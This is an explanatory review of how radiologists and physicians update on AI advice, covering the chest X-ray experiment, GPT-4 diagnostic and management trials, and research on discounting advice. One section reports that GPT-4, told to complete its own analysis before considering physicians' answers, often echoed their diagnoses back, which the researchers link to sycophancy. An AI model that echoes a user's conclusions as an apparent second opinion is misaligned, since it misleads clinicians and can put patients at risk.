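The radiologist and the AI work from the same X-ray, so their probabilities rest largely on the same evidence. In the experiment, radiologists who had not seen the AI's prediction still tended to give higher probabilities where the AI did. This was true even when comparing only patients who had the finding, or only patients who lacked it, so the radiologists' mistakes overlapped with the AI's.

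Suppose a finding has a base rate of 10%. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 35%, while the AI's output is 30%. On its own, the AI's output would be evidence of almost four to one for the finding, because it raises the probability from 10% to 30%. But it reflects the same shadow that the radiologist already took into account, and reflects it slightly less strongly. If only 25% of all cases with these two estimates turn out to have the finding, the AI's output should lower the radiologist's estimate by ten points.

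A radiologist who treats the output as fresh evidence raises their estimate instead. With both weights at 1, they would reach 67%. With the estimated weights of 0.26 and 0.87, they reach about 45%, a move of ten points away from both the AI's probability and the correct answer.

This second error, signal dependence neglect, fits a result that would otherwise be hard to explain. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities with the AI than without it, although correct updating would have lowered them on average.

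### Why one error wastes the AI's help and the other does harm

The two errors affect decisions differently. The researchers estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that the median participant treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed finding. Someone with those priorities should recommend follow-up whenever the probability is above roughly one third.

If the only error made by the radiologist from the first example is giving the AI too little weight (b = 0.26, d = 1), they move from 20% to 31% and do not recommend follow-up, though follow-up is warranted at the correct probability of 69%. They gain nothing from the AI's help, but they make the same decision they would have made without it.

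In general, if d is 1 and b is between 0 and 1, the radiologist's final probability lies between their own initial probability and the correct one. If this partial update crosses the threshold for follow-up, the full update would have crossed it too. A perfect updater would therefore also have changed every decision that the AI changes. Automation neglect alone can eliminate the benefit of AI, but it cannot make AI harmful.

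The guarantee fails when d differs from 1. At the estimated d of 0.87, a radiologist who starts at 32% moves to 34% even if the AI adds no information, which is enough to cross the threshold. Because 0.87 is close to 1, this should matter mainly in borderline cases.

Signal dependence neglect offers no such protection, whatever the weights. In the invented case with the shadow, suppose a second radiologist starts at 30% and the correct combined answer is 22%. Without AI, the radiologist rightly recommends no follow-up. With AI, the radiologist treats its 30% as new support, rises to about 40% and orders a follow-up that the evidence does not justify. Advice from an accurate AI can therefore turn a good decision into a bad one, even when the radiologist gives it little weight.

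Such losses were common enough in the experiment that the researchers recommend sending most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI.

### Testing the explanation

Nobody can directly observe whether a radiologist treats the AI as independent, so the researchers inferred it by comparing three versions of the equation. They used 11,420 pairs of judgements from designs 2 and 3, in which the same radiologist read the same case with and without AI. To estimate the correct combined probability, they trained a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, to predict the panel's verdict from the AI's output and the radiologist's unaided probabilities. They also used other radiologists' readings of the same case to reduce the effect of chance variation in any one reading.

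| Assumption about the radiologist | b | d | Misfit (J-statistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| treats the AI as independent, considers one finding at a time | 0.26 | 0.87 | 1.6 |
| allows for overlap, considers one finding at a time | 0.23 | 0.99 | 29.4 |
| allows for overlap, uses information about all findings | 0.49 | 1.02 | 28.4 |

The J-statistic measures how badly the data violate conditions that a correct model would satisfy. The first version fits much better than the other two, and formal tests reject both in its favour (p < 0.001). In all three versions, b is well below d, which indicates automation neglect.

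In the best version, b is 0.26, but the gap between 0.26 and 1 exaggerates how much useful information the radiologists disregarded. That version counts all of the AI's evidence as new, including the part the radiologist has already used, and even a perfect updater would discount that part. The third version counts only what the AI adds, and there b is 0.49.

The researchers then used the model to predict which readings the AI should improve. For each unaided reading, they compared how strong the AI's evidence would look if it were independent of the radiologist's own with how much it actually adds, and they sorted the readings into three groups on that basis. In the table, a negative number means the AI brought the radiologists closer to the panel.

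| What the AI really adds | Share of readings | Observed change | Perfect updating | Model with both errors | Model with automation neglect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| points the way it seems to, and is at least as strong as it looks | 24.7% | −0.111 | −0.238 | −0.030 | −0.155 |
| points the way it seems to, but is weaker than it looks | 53.8% | +0.033 | −0.009 | +0.002 | −0.008 |
| points the opposite way | 21.5% | +0.043 | −0.083 | +0.027 | −0.059 |

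In the last group, which makes up 21.5% of readings, a radiologist who takes the AI's evidence at face value updates in the wrong direction. AI made these readings worse, as the model with both errors predicts. The model with automation neglect alone wrongly predicts an improvement.

Weighted by group size, the observed changes sum to almost exactly zero, consistent with the lack of an average effect. By the same calculation, perfect updating would have brought the radiologists about 0.08 closer to the panel, more than a third of the usual distance. Some of that improvement would come from correcting the radiologists' tendency to overestimate rather than from the AI's information, since their probabilities averaged 23%, well above the panel's rate of 14.7%.

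The table also shows that the model predicts the right sign in every group but much smaller changes than those observed. It predicts almost no loss in the middle group, where the AI's evidence points the right way but is weaker than it looks, yet about two thirds of the total loss occurs there. Regression to the mean may explain some of the difference, because the groups depend on the unaided reading. Some readings that were unusually good or bad by chance would have changed in the observed direction on a second look without AI.

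### How secure is the result?

The claim that the AI beats 78% of the radiologists depends on treating the expert panel's judgment as correct. When the researchers used the average opinion of the other participants instead, the AI fell to between the 43rd and 48th percentile, which is about average. Giving little weight to an average reader's opinion is easier to defend, although a second opinion of that quality still has value.

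The average effect of AI also varies somewhat with the standard used to judge the readings, though none of the alternatives shows a large benefit. AI brought readings 0.006, or about 3%, closer to the panel's average probability, used here instead of its yes-or-no verdict. It moved them 0.019 further from other participants' readings of the X-ray alone.

Scoring radiologists by their distance from a yes-or-no verdict also rewards overconfidence. Suppose 15% of a group of patients have a finding. A radiologist who gives each of them the correct 15% has an average distance of 0.255 from the truth, while one who gives each of them 5% has an average distance of 0.185, which is a better score. A radiologist who rightly became less certain after seeing a middling AI prediction could therefore appear to get worse. This probably does not account for the losses, since perfect updating improves the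 score in all three groups of the table, and the pattern of gains and losses remains when the researchers first correct each radiologist's probabilities for miscalibration.

**Calibration and the low weight.** The same correction, which replaces the radiologists' unaided probabilities with calibrated ones, has a larger effect on the estimates of b and d, raising b to 0.59 and lowering d to 0.62. On these estimates, the radiologists still gave the AI's evidence less than full weight, but hardly less than they gave their own view, so automation neglect almost vanishes by the paper's definition. Signal dependence neglect holds up better, since the version of the model that includes it still fits best of the three. However, that version's J-statistic is 95, compared with 1.6 with the original probabilities, so the calibrated estimates come from a model that describes the data poorly.

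The researchers registered the experiment and its main comparisons in advance, but chose the method for estimating and comparing the updating models afterwards, which left more room for choices that happen to favour one explanation. Several checks reduce this concern. Another statistical method gives the same b and d and selects the same version. Across all findings with AI predictions, b is 0.18 and d is 1.05, and the version with signal dependence neglect is selected again, by a smaller margin. For the overall judgement of whether an X-ray is abnormal, b is only 0.15, but the tests do not distinguish between the three versions.

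In the 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues replace the random forest with gradient-boosted trees, another machine-learning method, and again find both errors.

CheXpert dates from 2019 and used images of only 320 by 320 pixels. Radiologists would have more to gain from a better system and might learn to give it more weight. But their information would still overlap with the AI's as long as both examine the same image.

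Participants in an experiment may not try as hard as they would with real patients. To test this, the researchers offered some radiologists in designs 1 and 3 the chance of a $120 gift card for accurate probabilities. The bonus made no detectable difference to accuracy, with or without AI. Radiologists with a bonus may have moved further toward the AI, but a joint test of the bonus effects on that measure was not significant. The participants were also about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the X-rays for Stanford, which suggests they took the task seriously.

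Agarwal and colleagues take no position on why the radiologists updated as they did. The radiologists may have processed probabilities badly, or processed them well but started from wrong assumptions about the AI. For example, a radiologist who believes that the AI is less accurate than it is will give it a low weight, and one who believes that it picks up features invisible to humans will treat it as independent of their own reading. A bias and wrong assumptions would produce the same b and d, but better information about the AI could correct the assumptions and might do nothing for a bias.

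### Some radiologists gain and others lose

The average effect of zero seems to arise because AI helps some radiologists and harms others, not because it does little for anyone. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?* describes a reanalysis of the data, published in *Nature Medicine*, that supports this explanation. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on both the original paper and the reanalysis, concludes that hospitals should not treat radiologists as a uniform group.

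The reanalysis covered 15 findings and 140 radiologists from the first two designs. On a scale of 0 to 100, AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from an increase of about 1.3 points to a decrease of about 1.4 points. Without AI, average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so these effects could change a radiologist's rank among colleagues but would rarely turn a weak reader into a strong one.

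Years of experience, a specialism in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools all failed to predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Accuracy without AI did not significantly predict benefit either when the team measured unaided error on one set of cases and improvement with AI on another. Using the same cases for both measurements makes the least accurate radiologists appear to gain most. Much of this is regression to the mean, since someone who had bad luck on a set of cases will tend to do better on the second attempt.

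The reanalysis found no link between radiologists' experience and the net effect of AI across all cases. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which measured accuracy after wrong suggestions, very experienced radiologists resisted those suggestions better than others did. Both results can hold because a reader who resists bad advice may also resist good advice, and the two effects can offset each other.

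### Do people really update in log-odds?

The weights b and d summarise behaviour, but people may not follow anything like the equation that contains them. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested that equation against other rules in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information a person receives, here an AI whose workings the participants did not know.) They showed 160 photographs of faces to 377 people in the United States, in a task that needed no special training. For each photograph, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw the AI recommend "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their estimate.

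The AI was right for 76% of the photographs. The participants' first judgements favoured the correct answer in 62% of cases and their final judgements in 66%, so they improved by less than a third as much as they would have by always following the AI. They left their estimate unchanged 78.6% of the time. A similar log-odds equation gave a weight of 0.51 on the AI and 0.78 on the first judgement, which again shows automation neglect, though milder than among the radiologists.

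However, the equation described the participants poorly. It captured 42% of the variation that could be predicted from the first judgement and the recommendation, while two rival rules captured about 91%. The equation fails at extreme probabilities. In log-odds, a very confident judgement is far from 50%, so the equation predicts that moderate evidence will barely change the probability. But participants moved most when the AI contradicted a confident first judgement. When the AI recommended "Over 21", participants who had put the probability at 10% or less went from an average of 2.5% to an average of 32%. The fitted equation predicts that someone at 2.5% would rise only to about 10%.

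Under one of the better rules, people change nothing if the recommendation agrees with the side of 50% they are already on. If it disagrees, they move part of the way to 50%, with a best estimate of 56% of the distance. This takes someone from 2.5% to 29%, close to what participants did. The rule also explains why so many estimates stayed the same. But even a more flexible version of it beat the log-odds equation for only 62% of participants.

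These participants were lay people who received a verbal recommendation, whereas the radiologists saw a probability, so Kovach and colleagues went back to the radiologists' data. When the AI's prediction was fairly confident (above 66% or below 33%), radiologists also tended to change their estimates more if it contradicted an extreme view. Kovach and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. If it holds up, radiologists do not apply one fixed discount to all AI predictions, and the value of 0.26 averages over cases where they hardly respond and cases where they respond strongly.

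The experiment with faces also partly tests whether mistaken beliefs about the AI cause the problem. Half of the participants were told how accurate the AI was overall, and how often it was right for people over and under 21. They updated in much the same way as those who weren't told. But the two groups also ended up with similar beliefs about the AI's overall accuracy, at 68% and 67% on average, so the information had corrected little. It also left out how often the AI is right about the particular faces on which it disagrees with the participant, which someone would need to know to avoid signal dependence neglect.

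## Why correct chatbot diagnoses do not reach physicians' answers

An image-reading AI automatically shows the radiologist its prediction. A physician using a chatbot has to type a question first, and the answer depends on the question. The physician may therefore never see a correct diagnosis that the chatbot could have given, let alone reject it.

### GPT-4 with and without a physician

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4.

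The cases describe real patients and come from a set of 105 that researchers have used since the 1990s to test diagnostic software. Nobody had published them, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. The Star's *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024) describes one case that the researchers later released as an example. When he walks, a 76-year-old man has severe pain in his lower back, buttocks and calves that began a few days after doctors widened one of his coronary arteries with a balloon. The correct diagnosis is cholesterol embolism, in which fragments of arterial plaque break off and block other vessels.

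For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had written them. Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). The researchers also gave each case to GPT-4 alone three times, using a prompt they had refined beforehand, and its median score was 92%.

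These percentages are rubric scores, not shares of correct diagnoses. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), which reused the rubric, reports that only 4 of the rubric's 19 points are for the final diagnosis and next steps. The rest are for naming plausible alternatives and giving the evidence for and against each one. A physician who adopted GPT-4's diagnosis but wrote down only half of its evidence would still score well below GPT-4. On the final diagnosis alone, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right compared with those without it (confidence interval 0.9 to 4.0). This difference could be due to chance, but the benefit may also be larger than the overall scores suggest.

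### What the trial measured and what its authors said later

Goh and colleagues did not ask physicians for a judgement before they consulted the chatbot, so the trial does not measure how often physicians adopted correct advice. Their own explanation is that GPT-4's output is sensitive to how people phrase their requests, and they suggest training physicians in prompting or giving them ready-made prompts.

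The idea that physicians dismissed good answers comes from an interview with co-author Adam Rodman after publication. He had gone back to the chat logs and found that "they didn't listen to AI when AI told them things they didn't agree with," The Star reports. His co-author Jonathan Chen noticed in the logs that many physicians treated ChatGPT like a search engine, asking, for instance, whether cirrhosis is a risk factor for cancer. He said only a fraction realised that they could paste in the whole case.

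Neither remark included a count. They also suggest different remedies, since better prompting would do little for a physician who dismisses whatever the chatbot says. A recent review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, notes that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause.

### Five places to lose a right answer

A correct diagnosis that GPT-4 could have supplied may fail to reach the physician's final answer because the physician:

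- does not consult the chatbot on that case
- asks it only a narrow question
- leaves out part of the case
- overlooks the right answer in the output
- sees the right answer and rejects it.

In *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) looked for the first three in the chat logs. They coded 95 cases from the diagnostic trial and 158 from *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial of decisions about patient care. They also interviewed 22 physicians who had tried GPT-4 on three sample cases.

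Physicians' failure to consult the chatbot explains very little. All 22 physicians whose logs survived from the diagnostic trial used it at some point. On four of the six cases, one or two of them did not use it, which amounts to 4 to 8 of the 95 case attempts. Even if each of these attempts scored lower by the full 18 points separating GPT-4 from unaided physicians, the average score would fall by at most about 1.5 points.

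To examine narrow questions and omissions, Siden and colleagues sorted the cases by how much the physician had typed in: the whole case, selected sections, a summary, or a short query. Pasting the whole case and typing short queries were the most common approaches, so Chen's "fraction" was not tiny. The researchers expected fuller input to raise scores, but no approach did better than the others. If incomplete input were the main problem, physicians who pasted the whole case should have come close to GPT-4's own score.

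This is a weak test, though, because the physicians chose their own approach. Some of those interviewed said they typed short queries when they already had a rough answer and needed one more fact. A physician who is stuck has more reason to paste in the whole case. If the whole-case group included more struggling physicians, that could have hidden a real benefit. Pasting in a case also differs from using the researchers' refined prompt.

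The interviews suggest that asking narrow questions and rejecting the chatbot's advice are partly the same problem. One physician asked only specific questions so as not to "have a computer give me a diagnosis initially". Others entered only the parts of the case they considered relevant, and one of them later found that the chatbot, when given everything, picked up details missing from the summary. A physician already committed to a diagnosis will tend to ask about it and select the findings that seem to bear on it. The chatbot is then unlikely to offer a different diagnosis, and the poor prompt in the log is a result of the physician's fixed opinion.

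Siden and colleagues did not check whether the chatbot's outputs were right, so we can't tell from their study how often it gave a correct diagnosis that the physician overlooked or rejected. Two interviewees found the long responses to a pasted case too wordy to be of much help, and a physician could miss a correct diagnosis in such a response. Most of the 16-point gap between GPT-4 and the physicians who used it remains unexplained, and some of it may reflect only how much evidence each wrote down.

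### Putting both analyses on the screen

Everett and colleagues followed up the first trial using the same six cases and rubric. Their system was GPT-4 with a long set of instructions and no additional training. A facilitator showed the 70 physicians how to paste in the case, which largely removed the problem of narrow questions. The system listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven next steps. It could then compare the physician's analysis with its own, mark where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Physicians could also discuss the case with it before submitting their final answers.

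The study randomly assigned physicians to two groups. In one, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians wrote their answers using conventional resources, pasted them and the case into the system, and then had to keep or revise their answers. Their initial answers also served as the baseline without AI.

The mean score was 75% at baseline, 82% with the AI second (a gain of 6.8 points, 95% interval 4.0 to 9.6) and 85% with the AI first (a gain of 9.9 points, 95% interval 4.7 to 15). GPT-4 alone had a mean of 87% and a median of 89.5%, reported as 90% in the paper's abstract.

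These results make stubborn rejection an unlikely explanation for most of the loss in the earlier trial. The physicians who answered first had already committed themselves in writing, yet they closed 7 points of their 12-point gap with the AI. The biggest practical change from the earlier trial was that everyone saw a full analysis of the full case.

Everett and colleagues scored the final diagnosis and next steps, which they call the clinically actionable decisions, out of 4 points. When physicians answered first and then saw the AI's advice, this score rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. In 8 cases, physicians abandoned a plan that had earned zero for one that earned full marks. Physicians had full marks in 61 of 146 cases before seeing the AI's advice, and about 60% of the other 85 improved. The AI cannot have had better advice in all of the cases that didn't improve,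 so 60% probably understates how often physicians took up useful advice. By this rough measure, they did so considerably more often than participants in the six studies pooled by Cabitza and colleagues, who adopted correct advice about a third of the time.

Some of the improvement may have come from physicians looking at the case a second time. The trial also cannot show how much came from getting better answers out of GPT-4 and how much from presenting them more persuasively, because no group received GPT-4's analysis of the whole case without the comparison and critique. The critique may have persuaded physicians who would otherwise have rejected a correct diagnosis. Physicians in this trial were also more used to chatbots, with 39% using generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% who used ChatGPT that often in the earlier trial. The true difference between the two trials could be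 small, because the earlier trial's confidence interval extends to a gain of 8 points, which is more than physicians gained here when they used the AI second.

### When the chatbot has read the physician's answer

The order in which physicians saw the AI made no clear difference to their total score (3 points in favour of AI first, interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the actionable decisions, however, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The researchers tested this difference as if every case were independent, although each physician contributed several, so the uncertainty is probably larger than the interval suggests.

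One possible reason is that physicians who answered first anchored on their own answers, but the order also changed GPT-4's advice. GPT-4 was supposed to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's answers, and it did not reliably do so. Everett and colleagues took 29 of these analyses from each group, covering the same two cases, and compared them with the diagnoses physicians had reached unaided. When GPT-4 had received the physician's answers, its list included all three of that physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When it had not, its list included all three diagnoses from a physician on the same case 3% of the time. For next steps, the rates of complete overlap were 52% and 24%.

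The researchers link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. It can arise when developers train models on human ratings that favour agreeable answers. A physician who starts with a wrong diagnosis may get it back as an apparent second opinion. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists gave too much weight to agreement based on the same image. A chatbot's agreement can simply repeat what the physician wrote, which adds no new evidence. Because the chatbot never disagreed, someone reading the log afterwards would find neither a bad prompt nor a rejected answer.

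It is unclear how many correct diagnoses GPT-4 missed because it repeated the physician's. It listed five diagnoses, so it still had room for two others after repeating the physician's three, and the comparison was not planned in advance and used two of the six cases. A system can also avoid this repetition by recording the physician's first judgement and withholding it from the model until the model has finished its own analysis.

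### Management decisions

Goh also led the trial of patient-care decisions, which had quite different results from the first trial even though physicians used ordinary ChatGPT with only basic training. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports on 92 physicians who worked through five cases about tests and treatment, receiving the information in stages. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

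The table shows how far assisted physicians closed the gap between unaided physicians' scores and the AI's. The scores from the first trial are medians, and the others are means.

| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
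| Management decisions | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |

The management trial suggests that physicians accept a chatbot's help with diagnosis as well as treatment. On its diagnostic questions, GPT-4 raised scores by 12.1 points (3.1 to 21), the largest gain for any type of question. *Augmentation or erosion* concludes that AI assistance has not improved open-ended diagnostic reasoning, which seems too pessimistic given the later results. It relies on the first trial alone, which it describes as the only randomised one.

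Physicians could match the chatbot's score without following its advice. In the interviews by Siden and colleagues, physicians generally disliked GPT-4's answers to management cases, found them too broad and relied more on their own experience. They may have reached a similar score by adding a few of its suggestions to their own plans. The comparison is also imprecise because it includes only 25 answers from GPT-4 alone. Assisted physicians could have scored anywhere from 9 points lower to 7 points higher than GPT-4.

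The scoring also favoured longer answers, because graders gave credit for appropriate actions and took nothing off for wrong ones. Adjusting for answer length reduced the gain with GPT-4 from 6.5 to 3.7 points. Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case. A separate check found a potential for severe harm in 7.7% of responses with GPT-4 and 7.5% without.

### What rejection costs as AI improves

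GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models diagnose better. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer model with attending physicians on real emergency cases. The medical reference service epocrates reports that, with the information available at triage, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians.

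An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), also reports results for later stages, using OpenAI's o1 on 79 cases. At triage, o1 was right or nearly right in 65.8% of cases, and the two physicians in 54.4% and 48.1%. By admission to a ward or intensive care, o1 had reached 79.7% and the physicians 75.9% and 68.4%. The AI's lead over the physicians' average shrank from about 15 percentage points to about 8 as more information came in.

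Models newer than o1 are now in wide use, and products made for physicians do not necessarily give the best advice. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Google's Gemini answered 97.4% of US medical licensing questions correctly in a recent comparison, ahead of two clinical tools, OpenEvidence (89.6%) and UpToDate (88.4%). In open-ended medical conversations, the leading general model scored 88.0% and the two clinical tools scored just over 60%.

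Chatbots have improved unevenly. On five primary-care problems, an early version of o1 estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test about as well as GPT-4 did. *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (epocrates, 2026) describes a test of 21 models that were relatively good at final diagnoses but consistently weak at differential diagnosis, the listing and weighing of alternatives. That weakness is a problem for any system meant to broaden a physician's thinking.

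Scoring may also partly explain some of the largest leads. In the letter *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd argues that the 55-point advantage Brodeur and colleagues found on one set of management cases cannot be cleanly attributed to a better model. The emergency comparison, which allenlimd calls well engineered, is less open to this objection.

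Rejecting the AI's advice does lead to more errors when the accuracy gap is wider. A physician who always ignores the AI gets fewer diagnoses right than one who always copies it, and the shortfall equals the AI's accuracy minus the physician's own. On the o1 figures, that is about 15 patients in 100 at triage and 8 at admission.

Most physicians do neither, so the table gives results per 100 cases for a physician who is right 70% of the time, rejects two thirds of correct advice and follows a sixth of incorrect advice, which is close to the pooled rates from the second-opinion studies. The calculation assumes that the physician's mistakes and the AI's are independent.

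| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right | 24 | 27 |
| Correct advice rejected | 16 | 18 |
| Physician right, AI wrong | 14 | 7 |
| Incorrect advice resisted | 12 | 6 |
| Net gain from the physician's use of the AI | 6 | 8 |
| Net gain from always copying it | 10 | 20 |

The physician is just as sceptical of the better AI and rejects only two more useful corrections, but this scepticism now prevents 6 errors instead of 12. The number of cases the physician would gain by copying the AI's answers therefore rises from about 4 in 100 to about 12.

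Such numbers may not fully apply to a real emergency department. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, stresses that the task was to produce second-opinion lists of diagnoses, not to make decisions in real time. The comparison also used only text, whereas a physician at triage can see and examine the patient, so the AI's lead may be smaller there.

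## Anchoring on one's own first impression

People give too little weight to advice from other people as well as from AI, so a clinician who keeps a wrong diagnosis after an AI contradicts it may not be biased against the AI. The usual explanation is that people know their own reasons but not their adviser's, and this applies to AI advice too. A radiologist remembers the shadow that led to a reading but sees only the AI's conclusion, perhaps with an outline on the scan.

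### Discounting advice from other people

*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) proposed this explanation and called the result egocentric discounting. Participants could tell good advice from poor but discounted both. In one experiment, they learned the correct answer after each question, so they could track their own accuracy and their advisers', but they still favoured their own opinions.

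Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, gave people different amounts of training in a judgement task and then offered them advice. According to Yaniv, participants moved only 20 to 30% of the way to the adviser's estimate. They took more advice from advisers with more training than they had, and experienced participants took about twice as much on the most important judgements, apparently to share responsibility for a possible mistake.

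In Yaniv's study of historical dates, participants gave advice an average weight of 0.27. In a sample question about when the Suez Canal opened, the student has answered 1905 and the adviser says 1830. A weight of 0.27 would move the student's answer to about 1885, whereas averaging the two dates gives 1867 or 1868, closer to the correct date of 1869. Averaging is a fair benchmark because advisers and participants were about equally accurate, with typical errors of 50 and 56 years. Of the 30 participants, 28 gave the advice an average weight below 0.5.

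In a second experiment, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from the participant's first estimate. The better-informed half of the participants gave nearby advice a weight of 0.33 and distant advice only 0.17. They gave the least weight to the advice that would have changed their answers most. Yaniv suggests that a knowledgeable person who meets a very different opinion concludes that the adviser is wrong. That inference is sometimes sensible, but it also keeps people from correcting mistakes they are confident about.

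All the advice in Yaniv's experiments came, or seemed to come, from people, so distrust of machines cannot explain why participants discounted it. A professional can prefer algorithms to human advisers and still stay too close to their own first judgement. The palliative-care clinicians who gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's were choosing between two outside opinions, whereas self-anchoring concerns how much weight people give an outside opinion relative to their own.

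### Forming an opinion without stating it

If the problem comes from committing to an answer, not asking people for an initial answer should help. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, tested this with students who estimated the calories in various foods. One group gave an estimate, saw five other people's estimates and then gave a final answer. Another group saw six people's estimates but not the name of the food, so they had no basis for an opinion of their own.

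The students who knew the food were more confident than those who knew less, but their average error was larger, at 76 calories compared with 66. Averaging the six estimates would have reduced the error to 55. The students who knew the food kept their first estimate unchanged in 52.5% of cases. They had six opinions, including their own, but were about as accurate as the average of two opinions picked at random.

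In a second experiment, the students who knew the food no longer had to give a first estimate. The errors were almost the same, at 76 and 66 calories. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel conclude that people form an opinion without being asked and then favour the advice closest to it. They also argue that, because nobody had stated a number, the result counts against the classic account of anchoring, in which a starting number pulls later estimates towards it. But participants may have thought of a number without typing it, so the experiment does not rule that account out.

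Showing a radiologist the AI's answer alongside the scan may therefore not prevent self-anchoring, since an impression can form within seconds. In a third experiment, students first estimated a food's calories from the advice alone, then learned the food's name and could revise. They changed about 80% of their estimates, yet their average error stayed at about 66 calories, compared with 78 for students who had known the food from the start. The closest equivalent in radiology would be to read the AI's report before opening the image. But the students had several advisers who were about as good as they were, and a radiologist with one AI may have less to gain.

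### Contrary advice gets a harder look

People also check advice more carefully when it contradicts them. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?* (Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, 2021) starts from a theory in which people quickly form a first interpretation, keep it as long as new information fits, and reason more slowly and deliberately when information conflicts with it. Someone whose first interpretation is wrong may then accept advice that confirms it with little scrutiny, but re-examine the evidence before accepting correct advice.

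The researchers asked 47 novices (medical students and physicians in their first year of practice) to think aloud while diagnosing COPD, a chronic lung disease. Each saw a CT image, a table of lung measurements and an AI recommendation. The image and the table always pointed to the right diagnosis. The AI was right in one case and wrong in another, although the introduction put its accuracy at 90%.

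When the AI agreed with them, participants typically decided after a brief look at the data and became more confident. When it disagreed, they weighed their own competence against the system's and reviewed the evidence again. One participant tried not to look at the advice to avoid distraction, while another thought it would be stupid not to believe a system that had learned the task.

Some novices still changed their diagnoses despite this extra scrutiny. Of the 8 who started with a wrong diagnosis and received correct advice, at least 4 switched, judging by the published totals. Of the 36 who started with a right diagnosis and received wrong advice, at least 12 abandoned it. Overall accuracy was 77% without advice, 90% with correct advice and 55% with incorrect advice. People who doubt their own reading may examine contrary advice closely and still accept it.

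*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jussupow and colleagues as evidence that experienced radiologists often ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis. The evidence for this claim is thin, since it comes from 12 experienced radiologists who each received correct advice on a single case.

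### Prostate scans read before and after the AI's answer

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, studied self-anchoring in specialists working in their own field. Eight practising radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy looked for clinically significant prostate cancer on MRI scans, a task on which even experienced readers often disagree. The study used biopsy results as the correct answers.

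In the first round, each radiologist diagnosed 75 patients. For each patient, they recorded a first judgement, then saw the AI's yes-or-no answer and an outline of any suspicious area, and could revise their judgement. At least 30 days later, they diagnosed 100 patients, 50 of whom had been in the first round. This time they first saw a summary of their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy, and their accuracy with its help, and had to correctly answer a question about the summary. They then saw the AI's answer from the start of each case.

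| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, 75 patients | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| Second round, 100 patients | not measured | 69.6% | 76.0% |
| 50 shared patients, first round | 62.5% | 65.7% | 70.0% |
| 50 shared patients, second round | not measured | 64.7% | 70.0% |

The AI's help improved the radiologists' accuracy in the first round, but they were still less accurate than the AI in both rounds. The gap in the first round was small enough to be due to chance.

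The radiologists and the AI disagreed in 181 of the 600 first-round readings, and the radiologists switched to the AI's answer in only 37 of them (20%). The AI was right in 109 of the disagreements, and the radiologists adopted its answer in 29 of those (27%). When it was wrong, they kept their own answer in 64 of 72 cases (89%). Switching gained them a net 21 correct answers, while always copying the AI would have gained 37.

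Some of this persistence could reflect caution, because missing a cancer is worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy. Chen and colleagues suggest that radiologists prefer to send suspicious cases for biopsy. Readers can use their published counts to separate the two kinds of disagreement.

| First judgement | AI's answer | Disagreements | AI right | Radiologist switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cancer | no cancer | 101 | 82 (81%) | 22 (22%) |
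| no cancer | cancer | 80 | 27 (34%) | 15 (19%) |

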